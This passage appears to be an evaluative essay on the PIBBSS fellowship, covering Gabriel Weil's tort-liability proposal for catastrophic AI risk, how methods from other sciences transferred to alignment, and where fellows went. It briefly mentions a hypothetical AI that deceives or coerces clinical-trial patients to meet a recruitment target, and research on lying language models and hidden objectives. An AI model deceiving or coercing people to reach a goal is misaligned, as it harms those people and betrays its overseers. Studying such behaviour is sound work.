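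The other problem is that nobody can collect damages for the worst harms. There would be no one to sue after human extinction, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the less extreme example of an AI that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer. Weil estimated in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that the largest current insurance policies are around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, a figure American regulators use, that would cover 1,000 deaths. A company that can lose at most $10 billion has a financial reason to account for only 1% of a trillion-dollar disaster.

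The solution in Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is to charge for the risk beforehand. When an AI does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), which LawAI, a legal research institute, republished, Weil gives figures for an imaginary case:

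1. A company uses an AI to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The AI can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them.
2. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. Each can prove $100,000 of harm.
3. Deploying a system that would do this carried a 1 in 500 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody could have collected. The expected harm is $1 trillion ÷ 500 = $2 billion.
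4. Each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. With 100 patients, the punitive damages come to $2 billion.

Weil's general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is

S = N × (Cₚ ÷ Cₜ) × (Eₚ ÷ Eₐ)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, here $2 billion. Cₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation and Cₜ is the total expected compensable harm, and their ratio here is 1/100. E is an elasticity, which measures how much precautions against a particular injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the injury would halve that risk, and 0.2 if it would reduce the risk by only 10%. Eₚ is the elasticity for this plaintiff's injury and Eₐ is the average elasticity.

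In the simple case, all the injuries have the same elasticity. Suppose instead that the AI deceived 50 of the patients, with an elasticity of 1, and injured the other 50 through an ordinary dosing error, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so each deceived patient would get about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the company now has much more reason to prevent deception than dosing errors.

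The arithmetic works only if a near miss was almost certain. If the chance of any such lawsuit was one in ten, a $2 billion award would cost the company $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it took. The award would have to be $20 billion to cover the whole risk, which is more than Weil thinks a company can currently insure. The formula divides by expected harm, which would correct for this if courts estimated that harm as of the time of deployment, but the award could then also become impossible to collect.

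Weil largely accepts the practical version of this objection, agreeing that his scheme wouldn't work well if companies expect warning shots to be rare. Companies might also train away the small, embarrassing failures and leave the dangerous ones. He relies on the elasticities to discourage this, since a precaution that doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe won't reduce the expected punitive damages either, unless it eliminates the lawsuits.

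The legal barriers are considerable. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let those damages greatly exceed compensation. In Weil's example, the ratio is 200 to 1. There is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never occurred. Weil argues that the change would fit one of their accepted purposes, deterring conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. He thinks legislatures are more likely to make the change than courts. Legislatures could also act before the first case and require companies to carry insurance, so a company that underrates the danger would have to convince an insurer to cover it.

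Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that juries could calculate such awards. Weil replied that juries already set damages for pain and suffering, and that their errors matter little if the awards are right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. This is a fair answer to random error, but experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ enormously. A jury's award could therefore depend mostly on which expert it believed, and nobody knows whether the errors would average out.

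Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil disagrees, because regulators would have to know which precautions make AI safe, and he doubts that even the leading companies know. Under liability, the companies would have to find out for themselves. He doesn't oppose regulation, but he wants any new law to state that following its rules doesn't protect a company from being sued.

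Weil was still promoting the framework in February 2026, when he presented it at Harvard Law School, including an insurance requirement that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. According to the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on technology and society, he regularly advises legislators and serves on PrincInt's board. The talk and the advisory work suggest that the proposal has an audience, although advising legislators does not mean the law will change.

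### Testing models for consciousness

Eleni Angelou, a fellow in 2023, compared two ways of studying language models. Researchers can observe how a model responds, as behavioural psychologists do with people and animals, or they can examine its internals, as neuroscientists do with brains. Angelou tried the first approach on models without further training, testing how easily prompts could get them to do a task, and then wrote about the methodological problems.

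Euan McLean, a fellow in 2024, developed a framework for investigating whether language models have phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. He proposed experiments on metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own mental states, and distinguished direct from indirect forms. For example, a model that reports being unsure of an answer might be detecting its own uncertainty, or it might be inferring from the question that most people would find it hard. Only detecting its own uncertainty looks much like introspection, but both processes can produce the same report. During the project McLean also changed his mind considerably about computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, though PIBBSS did not record in which direction. Finding the right kind of self-monitoring in a model could be strong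 evidence of consciousness if functionalism is true, but if it is false, a model could pass all of these tests without being conscious.

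## How well did methods from other fields carry over?

Weil could apply tort law to AI companies with almost no changes, whereas neuroscientists found that only some of their methods suited neural networks. Methods had also carried over unevenly in PIBBSS's first summer. In its 2022 review, PIBBSS grouped the 18 projects into six target areas, based on the part of AI safety each was meant to help, and compared how they had gone. Its public reviews of 2023 and 2024 don't include such a comparison.

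| Target area | Share of portfolio | Fellows | Projects | Organisers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 25–30% | about 5 | 4 | among the most consistent |
| Alignment of complex systems | 20–25% | about 4 | 3 | among the most consistent |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 5–10% | about 2 | 2 | among the most consistent |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 25–35% | about 5 | 5 | uneven, with less excited mentors |
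| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 5–10% | 2 | 2 | no verdict on progress |
| Social and technical ethics of machine learning | 10% | 2 | 2 | no verdict on progress |

Agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds together made up 50 to 55% of the portfolio. About half of those projects, four or five out of nine, gained what the organisers called research momentum. The foundational work on prosaic alignment applied cognitive science, evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to topics such as interpretability, scaling laws and machine deception. Some of these projects also gained momentum, but the results varied more, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards than about the rest. The projects that went well were mostly by fellows who already knew machine learning.

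PIBBSS gives no success count for the prosaic projects. Suppose it was two out of five, against five out of nine in the more conceptual areas. If those seven successes were distributed at random among the 14 projects, the prosaic ones would get two or fewer half the time. The counts are too small to support the organisers' conclusion, so it has to rest on what they and the mentors saw of the work.

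### Why a shared vocabulary helped

The organisers attributed this mostly to shared language. A decision theorist who joins an agent foundations project already talks about beliefs, utilities and policies, and the project's open questions resemble those in decision theory. Much the same is true of information theory, complex systems and cognitive science. PIBBSS only had to steer these fellows towards the questions in their own fields that matter most for alignment.

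Fellows who wanted to apply evolutionary theory to deep learning had to invent concepts before they could start. For example, the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. Suppose half the beetles in a population are 10 mm long and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 12 mm long and leave three each. If offspring are as long as their parents, the average rises from 11 mm to 11.5 mm, entirely through selection.

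When the equation is applied to a neural network in training, there is only one network, so selection has no variation to act on. The whole change counts as a difference between the network before and after a training step, which is true but useless. A biologist could instead treat circuits inside the network as the competing individuals, but would then have to decide where one circuit ends and what counts as its offspring.

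Evolutionary ideas carried over more easily to groups of models. In Vallinder and Hughes's Donor Game, for example, it is clear what varies, what gets passed on and what does the selecting. Whether a theory transfers can depend on which part of AI the fellow applies it to.

The organisers also blamed their own teaching, and planned to add machine-learning algorithms and interpretability to the introductory lectures. For prosaic projects, they also decided to give more weight to applicants' earlier experience of machine learning. This should help, but it makes success harder to interpret, because a fellow who already knows machine learning may do well by doing good machine learning, with biology or physics contributing little.

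### Easy transfer and indirect effects

PIBBSS acknowledged that work on the concepts of agency and mind mostly helps safety indirectly. It may help people better predict how AI will behave, or give later researchers a clearer idea of what to specify and what to look for inside a network. Outsiders contributed more easily to this conceptual work than to prosaic alignment, which is much closer to methods that a developer could use.

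This makes selecting projects awkward. Choosing those most likely to make progress in three months will tend to bring in more theory, while choosing those with the most direct effect on AI systems will favour applicants who already know machine learning, some of whom could have entered the field without PIBBSS.

Weil applied tort law to AI developers without needing new concepts, and a change in the law would affect those developers directly.

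### Which disciplines came

PIBBSS has also found it hard to recruit from law and the other theoretical social sciences. Based on the 2022 applications, the organisers ranked philosophy, physics and the brain sciences as the easiest fields to recruit from, followed by biology and computational social science.

The imbalance persisted in 2023. Ammann and Nešić reported that most fellows that year studied natural rather than social systems, and said they had gained more traction with people in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. They still believed that social systems had valuable lessons to offer, and they listed Weil's move into alignment first among the year's highlights.

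In its call for winter 2026–27, PIBBSS names political and economic theory, linguistics, media studies and the humanities among the relevant fields. It no longer names law, although the list is still open-ended.

### More senior fellows and more papers

By 2023 the typical fellow was a postdoc or near the end of a PhD, and the 2024 cohort was even more senior. PIBBSS also reported that the 2024 fellows did more work on present-day machine-learning systems and produced more that was ready to publish. Judging by the project descriptions, about five of the 18 fellows in 2023 worked on language models, compared with six of the 12 in 2024. Agustín Martínez Suñé, for example, combined language models with automated planning to give measurable safety guarantees for AI agents. Baram Sosis tried several ways of measuring a language model's beliefs during step-by-step reasoning, and attempted to apply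 models of bounded rationality, which describe how agents decide with limited time and information.

One mentor called a result from that summer "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). Mentors tend to be generous, but that is still a good outcome for someone new to the field after three months.

Ammann had wanted some of this shift. In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), a post by the donor Ryan Kidd, she wrote that many theoretical ideas she had found compelling never led to anything tangible, because nobody could test them. She wanted about 10 to 15% of each cohort to do empirical machine learning, and would start to worry about losing something essential if the share rose above 20%. Clarke's mentor, Joseph Bloom, suggested 10 to 20%. He argued that people with unusual backgrounds, who might not get into more selective programmes, could bring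 new ideas to interpretability. He had also seen theorists and experimenters learn from one another at the PIBBSS retreat.

Ammann's figure works out to one or two people in a cohort of 12. The 2024 cohort may well have exceeded it, depending on whether an experiment on cooperation between chatbots counts as machine learning. After that cohort, PIBBSS planned to balance technical and theoretical work better.

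The increase in finished papers is weaker evidence of successful transfer than it looks. Short projects that end in a paper usually involve an experiment. Within three months, a researcher can form a hypothesis, train or query a small model, and write up the result, even if it is unexpected. Corlouer, Clarke and Vallinder all had projects of roughly this kind. Researchers seldom develop a new theory that fast unless others have already begun it, as was the case with Wache's factored spaces. A cohort that runs more experiments will therefore tend to produce more papers, even if methods from other fields transfer no better than before.

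### Trading zones

In late 2024, PIBBSS researcher Lauren Greenspan and her colleagues returned to the language problem in *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*. They borrowed the idea of a trading zone from the historian of science Peter Galison, who used it to explain how scientists cooperate without fully understanding one another.

In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), Galison describes the puzzle that led him to the idea. Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists before and after a revolution, such as Newton's followers and Einstein's, mean different things by the same words and cannot fully translate one another's terms. Galison found that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in physics also differ about what exists and what counts as proof. By Kuhn's criteria, they should be unable to understand one another even within a single period, yet they work together all the time.

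Galison found his answer in studies of trading ports and other places where people with no common language do business. They begin with a few shared words and may develop a pidgin, a simplified mixed language for particular purposes. Occasionally the pidgin becomes a creole, a language complete enough for children to grow up speaking. Traders also don't need to agree on what their goods mean. Two people can exchange a salt shaker for a statuette even if one regards the statuette as sacred and the other as an ornament.

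The scientific examples in *Trading Plans* (Galison, 2013) include the wartime radar laboratories at MIT. The physicists there knew electromagnetism as a mathematical theory, and the radio engineers knew how to design equipment. The two groups developed shared calculations and diagrams while remaining physicists and engineers.

Galison's account is more encouraging than the explanation in the 2022 review. If he is right, an evolutionary biologist and a machine-learning researcher can cooperate without first matching every concept in one field to a concept in the other. They need a task they both care about and enough common terms to carry it out. Clarke's project fits this description fairly well, because a cancer researcher and an interpretability researcher could both understand a count of how often two latents are active together.

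Greenspan and her colleagues use the term "boundary object" for something that brings different groups together, and they propose that the safety case play this role in AI safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. American nuclear regulators, for instance, require engineers to show that a new reactor design would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years on average. Engineers can estimate this frequency because the physics is well understood. In AI, applied scientists would build the safety case, basic researchers would work on the gaps in knowledge that weaken it, and policymakers would turn it into rules.

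As its authors recognise, the proposal has a practical problem because nobody can yet make a robust safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. Radar engineers and physicists could switch on a transmitter and find out whether it worked, but people collaborating on a safety case that doesn't exist yet have much less to test their ideas against.

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* separates two obstacles. Research may not be legible, meaning that applied scientists can't see why it matters, or it may not be oriented, meaning that the people doing it aren't trying to help with safety. Much of interpretability is both legible and oriented. Agent foundations is oriented but mostly opaque to applied scientists, and work in neuroscience or physics often starts out neither. So even when a decision theorist moves easily into agent foundations, someone still has to explain the results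 to people who build and test AI.

In *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, Greenspan (2025) hopes that many small collaborations between basic scientists, applied scientists and governments will gradually merge, developing a common language that more people can follow, until the whole field can coordinate on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN is an imperfect model because most of its founders were physicists, who already shared a discipline and mainly needed to share costs.

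Galison developed the idea of trading zones to describe collaborations, and Greenspan and her colleagues acknowledge that using it to plan one is unorthodox. His examples are largely ones that worked, so they cannot show how often such attempts fail. They also tend to involve more time than the roughly twelve weeks a fellow has. The MIT radar project, for example, had about five years and the urgency of war.

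### Separating the causes

The organisers and mentors who chose the fellows also judged their projects, and no target area in 2022 had more than about five fellows. Between 2022 and 2024, the fellows' seniority, their topics and the support they received all changed. PIBBSS also raised its bar as applications increased, so that the number of people passing the first stage stayed the same. Over the same period, language models became much better and easier to experiment on, which would have helped any cohort.

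The organisers judged success by momentum in 2022 but reported mentors' marks out of ten in 2024, so the two years' results can't be compared directly.

An experiment could isolate the effect of training fellows in machine learning. PIBBSS could admit its fellows as usual, group them by seniority and type of project, and randomly assign half of each group to an intensive course. Reviewers who didn't know which fellows had taken the course would then rate the results, ideally a year or more later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 25% to 50%, PIBBSS would need about 110 fellows, more than it had in its first five summers.

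This experiment would still not show whether the fellows' original fields had contributed anything. To find out, PIBBSS would need to compare the fellows with machine-learning researchers who had similar experience and equally good mentors, and who worked on the same questions for the same length of time. If the machine-learning researchers did as well as the neuroscientists, neuroscience was probably not the reason the projects succeeded.

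Reassessing old projects would be cheaper. The first three cohorts had 50 fellows, and outside reviewers could rate all their work on one scale and record each fellow's seniority, knowledge of machine learning and type of support. They could compare, for instance, senior fellows who were new to machine learning with junior fellows who knew it well. Much of the material already exists. In 2023, PIBBSS offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation of the first summer with people assessing projects, subject to some limits on sharing, and it makes the full version of its 2024 review available to funders.

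Reviewers would also need a sensible standard for newcomers, since scientists who change fields usually do less well at first. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* describes a study that measured how far papers departed from their authors' usual work. Of the papers that departed least, 7.4% were in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those that departed most.

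The study also compared papers by the same person, because weaker researchers might move more often. Papers that stayed close to a researcher's earlier work were 2.1% more likely to have a high impact, and those that moved far from it were 1.8% less likely. If these figures are percentage points, the gap shrinks only from 5.2 points to 3.9, so differences between researchers explain little of it. The penalty also appeared at every career stage. A fellow's first alignment paper should therefore be compared with what other scientists produce just after a similar move, because even a method that transfers well could look like a failure next to the work of people who have studied AI for years.

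## Did the fellows stay in AI safety?

If changing fields makes a scientist's first papers weaker, most of the benefit of recruiting one has to come from later work, which only people who stay will do. Some PIBBSS fellows have stayed. A neuroscientist from the first cohort now works on alignment at Anthropic, and a cancer researcher from the third works at the British government's AI Security Institute. But nobody seems to have published a count of how many others stayed, or a good estimate of how many would have entered the field without the fellowship.

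### What the organisers reported

Before the first summer, sceptics doubted that people from such varied fields would commit to alignment for long. PIBBSS wrote afterwards that it had seen nothing to confirm this, but that it was largely too early to tell. It reported significant effects on 12 of the 20 fellows that would not have happened without the programme.

PIBBSS based the figure of 12 largely on the fact that many fellows had known little or nothing about AI risk before, so it is not a count of career changes. Some of them then changed their research or career, some took jobs and some started helping to build the field, but the review gives no numbers for these groups. PIBBSS also estimated that at least 11 to 15 fellows had gained significant exposure to AI risk, and expected "some of them" to keep contributing.

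The summer also had smaller, more concrete results, including three to five long-term collaborations. Three fellows were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists, and another was organising a workshop at ALife, a conference on artificial life. The workshop took place, and PIBBSS helped run it.

After the 2023 summer, Ammann and Nešić wrote that the fellows' lasting commitment had surprised them, and that moving people into AI safety who would not otherwise have entered it had gone better than in 2022. They gave no number for either year. They wrote the internal report behind their review in the month the fellowship ended and published the review while choosing the next cohort, so "lasting" can only have meant months. Some fellows had published work on AI risk or taught university courses on AI safety. Others had joined the Astra fellowship or organisations such as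 Apart, or had become PIBBSS affiliates. PIBBSS pays its affiliates, so these posts are weaker evidence that other employers wanted the fellows.

For 2024, PIBBSS described individual cases and again gave no total. It was fairly careful about some of them, saying for example that Aron Vallinder's project fitted the direction he was already going in. Shaun Raviv spent the summer studying AI safety to prepare for writing about it as a journalist. That could turn out to be very useful, but a count of people who took research jobs wouldn't include him.

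Principles of Intelligence reports on its home page that 73 alumni have been "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". That is roughly everyone who had finished the fellowship by then, so the figure probably includes people who went back to the universities they came from.

The mentors' survey answers were mostly favourable, but they are about the summer itself and give little information about where the fellows went next. The fellows' own comments are a little more useful. One fellow in 2023 reported being more confident about working in the field after seeing what full-time alignment research was like and gaining a research community. Another had worked seriously with five people on research and two on engineering, and now felt able to take research questions to about 30 more. Such contacts could determine whether someone who arrived with none stays in AI safety.

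### Moves that would have happened anyway

The number of fellows who entered AI safety because of the programme can be well below the number who stay. Suppose that 10 of 20 fellows work on AI safety three years later, but 6 of them would have done so without the fellowship. The programme then caused 4 people to enter the field. If it also brought the other 6 in a year earlier, it added 6 years of work in total. If a former fellow takes a job that another good candidate would otherwise have filled, the benefit is only the difference between what the two would achieve in it.

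It is hard to estimate how many fellows would have moved into AI safety without the fellowship, because applicants select themselves. PIBBSS asks for people who are "motivated to make AI safe and beneficial", and a biologist who chooses to spend a summer on AI safety is already much more likely than other biologists to end up in the field. Some fellows had links to the field before they started. PIBBSS thanked Guillaume Corlouer for his help with the 2022 programme, a year before he became a fellow.

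In 2022, the organisers looked at what fellows already knew about AI risk before the fellowship. This was reasonable at the time, because someone who has barely heard of AI risk is unlikely to be about to change career over it. The approach has become less reliable since ChatGPT came out, because scientists now hear about AI risk often and have more ways into the field.

PIBBSS could get better evidence by following up the applicants it nearly accepted. It interviews people in several rounds, so it should know who they are. If 60% of fellows and 30% of near misses were working on AI safety two years later, about 42 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. PIBBSS already has more than 42 alumni. The near misses would probably be slightly weaker candidates, which would make the programme look more effective than it is, but even a rough comparison would be much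 better than none. Asking applicants before the decision what they plan to do if rejected would also help.

### Five people and where they went

| Fellow | Earlier field | Cohort | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Kirchner | Neuroscience | 2022 | Researcher, Anthropic |
| Daniel Herrmann | Logic and philosophy of science | 2022 | Assistant professor of philosophy, University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill |
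| Gabriel Weil | Climate law and policy | 2023 | Associate professor of law, Touro University |
| Agustín Martínez Suñé | Formal methods in computer science | 2024 | Research associate, University of Oxford |
| Matthew Clarke | Computer models of cancer | 2024 | Research scientist, UK AISI |

PrincInt quotes all of them except Clarke on its home page, so they are not a random sample. They do show how much these moves can differ, and that some are harder to credit to the fellowship than others.

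Kirchner made the most complete change of field. He used to study how synapses are organised in the developing visual cortex, according to the Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner*. He has since worked on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and on auditing models for hidden objectives. Before Anthropic, he was on OpenAI's alignment team, according to Max Planck PhDnet's podcast episode *Neuroscience, AI & OpenAI*. He also returned to PIBBSS to mentor Nischal Mainali in 2023 and later Jan Bauer. The fellowship is short of mentors, so alumni who return in that role are especially valuable to it.

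Kirchner says PrincInt gave him the environment he needed to move from neuroscience into alignment. But he was clearly interested already. In June 2022, the month the first fellowship began, he published advice on AI safety for students of neuroscience and cognitive science in *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*. He might well have found another way into the field, though the fellowship could still have made the move faster or easier.

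The evidence that the fellowship changed a fellow's career is stronger for Weil. In Touro Law Center's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, he said he had known about AI risk for several years without seeing a role for himself. During the fellowship he learned enough of the technical side to follow the debate, and noticed that people who were not lawyers were discussing liability without engaging with existing tort law, a problem he could fix fairly quickly. Those years of inaction are decent evidence that he would have stayed out of the field without the fellowship, although many people in law also became interested in AI in 2023.

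Weil stayed at his law school. He got a grant from Open Philanthropy, partly to hire a research assistant, and started teaching a course on law and AI. The Institute for Law & AI's page *Prof Gabriel Weil* now lists him as an associate professor, a higher rank than he held during the fellowship, and as a senior fellow at the institute.

Whether Herrmann stayed in AI safety depends on the definition. He was a PhD student in 2022 and is now a philosophy professor who describes himself as a decision theorist, formal epistemologist and philosopher of AI. He says the relationships he made as a fellow still influence how he thinks about his work, and that connecting academic philosophy with AI safety is a large part of how he tries to make a difference. Counting only people in AI safety jobs would leave him out, which seems wrong if he keeps working on questions that matter to the field.

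Martínez Suñé did a PhD in Buenos Aires on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as specified, and then built tools for checking smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. On his University of Oxford page, *Agustin Martinez Sune*, he writes that the fellowship led him to focus on combining formal verification with AI safety. PIBBSS calls his postdoc offer a direct result of the summer and credits him with starting work on an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina. His old homepage, *Agustín Martinez Suñé*, describes him as "transitioning to a career in AI safety", but the page is undated, so it is unclear whether he had decided to switch before he applied.

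Clarke moved from cancer research to UK AISI in several steps. Surgery with a long recovery interrupted his three months at PIBBSS, and his study of sparse autoencoders was unfinished when they ended. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Hardik Bhatnagar and Bloom therefore asked donors for at least $6,400, enough to pay Clarke and Bhatnagar $3,000 each for a month and cover $400 of computing. They warned that both men might leave early because they were applying for safety jobs and to MATS, another research training programme, but thought that leaving early would probably be a good outcome.

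He then took part in SPAR, another mentoring programme. There he worked on a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data, as Clarke explains in *Gradient Routing*. PIBBSS, SPAR and his mentor Joseph Bloom could all reasonably claim some credit for his present job, and if each programme counts him as a full transition, the field's totals will be too high. His case also shows how precarious the months after a fellowship can be. Feedback from the 2024 cohort and its mentors included a request for more structured support after the summer, and PIBBSS said it would work on this.

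### The pull of academic careers

PIBBSS thought academic incentives were part of the reason its first summer's output was slow and geared toward papers. In its view, a fellow's obligations elsewhere could reduce the time spent on the project and influence both the choice of topic and the kind of result the fellow aimed for. One reinforcement-learning project that began in the 2022 fellowship was not published until 2024, at the cognitive science conference CogSci.

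PIBBSS planned, among other remedies, to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives. This was hard to combine with the move towards more senior fellows, because postdocs need publications to get their next job, and hiring committees in their own fields may not care about alignment. Students risk less by switching fields, but they also bring less expertise. PIBBSS came to rely more on required reports and a public symposium, which get results out sooner without requiring fellows to give up on papers.

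People can stay in AI safety while pursuing an academic career. Three of the five people in the table work at universities. A professor with a secure job can change subject without changing employer, and can involve students in the new work. Yevgeny Liokumovich, the Toronto mathematician in the 2024 cohort, hoped to supervise his students and postdocs on AI safety. PIBBSS thought he might not have taken up the subject without the fellowship. If several students and postdocs stayed in the field, one professor's move into AI safety could add more researchers than one fellow's move to a lab.

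The stage between finishing a PhD and getting a permanent job is harder. Principles of Intelligence now offers two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, to work on mathematical foundations for AI. These positions let researchers do this work as part of an academic career. They should suit mathematicians well, but they will help biologists or legal scholars at the same stage much less.

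### What outsiders can check

Reading the fellows' work is one way to judge whether they moved into AI safety. When a reader asked why the 2022 review had no links to that work, the organisers replied that the review was for people running similar programmes and didn't aim to cover individual projects. Much of the work was also unpublished, and they wanted fellows and mentors to decide what to release and how. They did link to two forum posts by one team. They also thought that partial results and mentors' private reasons for liking a project made detailed evaluation difficult.

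This was fair to the fellows, and PIBBSS has published much more about later cohorts, but the career claims are still hard to check. The 2023 review drew on an internal report, and the full 2024 review is available only to funders. PIBBSS could release totals without naming former fellows, who may not want their career decisions published. As of late 2026, there appeared to be no public alumni survey and no independent evaluation of the fellowship.

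Some donors have commented publicly. Ryan Kidd praised the programme's record with experienced academics. Gavin Leech wrote on PIBBSS's funding page that the impressive new people he meets in AI safety quite often entered the field, or turned professional, through PIBBSS. Leech disclosed that he had volunteered on the admissions team. He is also more likely to meet fellows who stayed than those who left, so his remark is good evidence that the fellowship has produced some good people, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

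The best outside sign that fellows stayed may be that Open Philanthropy funded PIBBSS again in 2025, with much more money. A record of the new grants lists them under "capacity building", which suggests that the funder cared about people entering the field as well as about the research. Open Philanthropy could also have asked for the fuller reports before deciding, but if it did, it has not published what it learned from them.

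## Why did PIBBSS begin to fund longer work and hire its own researchers?

Matthew Clarke had to ask donors for money to finish his project because the fellowship lasts only about three months. By then PIBBSS was already paying a few other researchers for longer. In October 2023, soon after the fellowship's second summer, PIBBSS advertised for affiliates, researchers to whom it would pay a salary for six months, and possibly a year or more, to develop their own line of work. Over roughly the next two years, the organisation also hired research staff, changed its leaders and took a new name.

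### Six months instead of three

Fellows could arrive knowing little about AI risk, but affiliates already had to understand it well, have a promising research plan and be able to work without much direction. PIBBSS paid affiliates $5,000 a month, or more for exceptional candidates. It also accepted people who wanted to work part time or keep an existing research job. Affiliates had to write a report and attend a retreat every quarter. Each had a contact at PIBBSS, with whom they typically had a call every two weeks, and could get help with conferences, computing power and office space.

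The organisers treated the programme as an experiment and were prepared to scale it down if it didn't help. They would count it a success if affiliates published good results, tested a neglected idea, started a research group or won independent funding. They hoped it would eventually support researchers over the long term, perhaps with permanent positions.

In late 2023, while choosing its first four to six affiliates, PIBBSS told donors that it would have liked to make at least two more offers. Each affiliate cost $35,000 for six months, including a standard salary of $30,000. PIBBSS expected the first affiliates to start between mid-December and mid-January, and it had five by April 2024.

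Guillaume Corlouer, who had been a fellow the previous summer, and a co-author named Dombrowski began and finished a study of lying in language models during the first round of the programme. A workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, accepted the study.

The longer posts also suited people too established to spend a summer as trainees. Fernando Rosas, a lecturer at the University of Sussex who studies complex systems, had published more than 125 papers when he became an affiliate. He had looked at AI before and seen only vague talk about policy and engineers building bigger models. A PIBBSS retreat in March 2024 convinced him there was work he could do, and he kept his university posts while doing it.

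### Ammann's case for experiments

Nora Ammann, who led PIBBSS until June 2024, had been rethinking its research since the summer of 2023. In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, she wrote that she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs" after two years. She concluded that theorists who work without experiments have trouble deciding what to do next or telling whether they are making progress.

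The 2022 team's conjecture that a system becomes a more robust optimiser as its agent gains more choices is a plausible example. Somebody could test it by training a small agent in a simulated world, giving it extra actions, and counting the starting points from which it still reaches its target. If the number fell, the team would have to revise the conjecture or its definitions. Corlouer's fellowship project did have this kind of feedback, because he could compare his training runs with what singular learning theory predicts for a Bayesian learner.

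Ammann still wanted PIBBSS to support ambitious theoretical work that drew on several disciplines and could be tested repeatedly against real systems. Her eventual standard for a theory was "interventionist" value, meaning that people can use it to change a system, or design a new one, and reliably get the result they intended. A theory that nobody can test yet might deserve support, but the most useful next step is usually to find a prediction it makes about something that exists.

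Ammann proposed "idea readiness levels" for research, modeled on the scale engineers use to grade how ready a new technology is. In NASA's version of that scale, level 1 means that someone has observed the basic principles, level 3 is a proof of concept, and level 9 is a system that has worked on a real mission. Ammann wanted PIBBSS to take ideas from levels 1–3 to levels 5–7, where she thought it could help most.

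She didn't define each level, but she thought an idea at levels 5–7 has usually produced some early evidence that outsiders can judge, and has entered the wider discussion. Other organisations can support it from there. She knew of very few places where people could quickly test and revise ideas at levels 1–3.

Moving an idea that far normally takes several rounds of testing and revision, but a three-month fellowship has time for perhaps one. Ammann's best example of PIBBSS filling the gap was the neuroscientist Adam Shai, an affiliate who applied computational mechanics to language models. She acknowledged that his ideas were already relatively mature when PIBBSS began to help. His success is therefore better evidence that PIBBSS can speed up a promising programme than that it can develop one from a level 1 idea.

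### New leaders and research staff

In April 2024 PIBBSS had three full-time staff: Ammann, Dušan Nešić and Lucas Teixeira. It advertised for more that month, without a fixed job description. It wanted people with some mix of research, engineering and management skills who would join the core team and help decide its direction, and it paid candidates for trial work. PIBBSS said it had been moving away from general efforts to bring people into AI safety, though it would keep those that fitted well with its research. It expected this shift to continue and perhaps speed up.

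Ammann left the leadership two months later. In *New Executive Team and Board*, she explained that she was joining the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. She hadn't thought of leaving until David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, encouraged her to apply. Nothing suggests that she left over PIBBSS's direction, much of which she had set herself. She became president of its new board.

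Nešić continued to run operations, and Teixeira took charge of research. Teixeira had joined around the time of the first call for affiliates and had managed the affiliates' research since then. Before that, Teixeira had worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, first as someone who used the history and philosophy of science to help researchers who were stuck, and later as a research engineer. This combination of experience is unusual and useful for getting theorists to run experiments.

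Two of the other board members already knew the fellowship from its projects. Gabriel Weil had been a fellow, and Tan Zhi-Xuan had worked with Ninell Oldenburg on how agents learn a community's rules. Ben Goldhaber directed FAR Labs, a workspace for AI safety researchers. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had a record of finding academics who could contribute to AI safety. He had brought in the mathematician Daniel Murfet, which led to developmental interpretability, the use of singular learning theory to study how structure forms in a network during training.

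PIBBSS wanted to do more of this kind of scouting. For the summer of 2024 it hired the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, the interpretability researcher Eric Winsor, and Lauren Greenspan, who had trained in high-energy physics. They were to set the affiliate programme's technical priorities and start looking for candidates. The search, which PIBBSS called "horizon scanning", involved surveying other sciences for ideas that could become AI safety research programmes and for people who could lead them.

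When PIBBSS only ran a fellowship, it could leave much of the judgement about projects to mentors. Once it was choosing which ideas to support for a year, it needed its own researchers who could tell a promising application of physics from a superficial one. It also hoped that researchers who followed several lines of work would notice connections that specialists in each had missed.

### The proposal to donors

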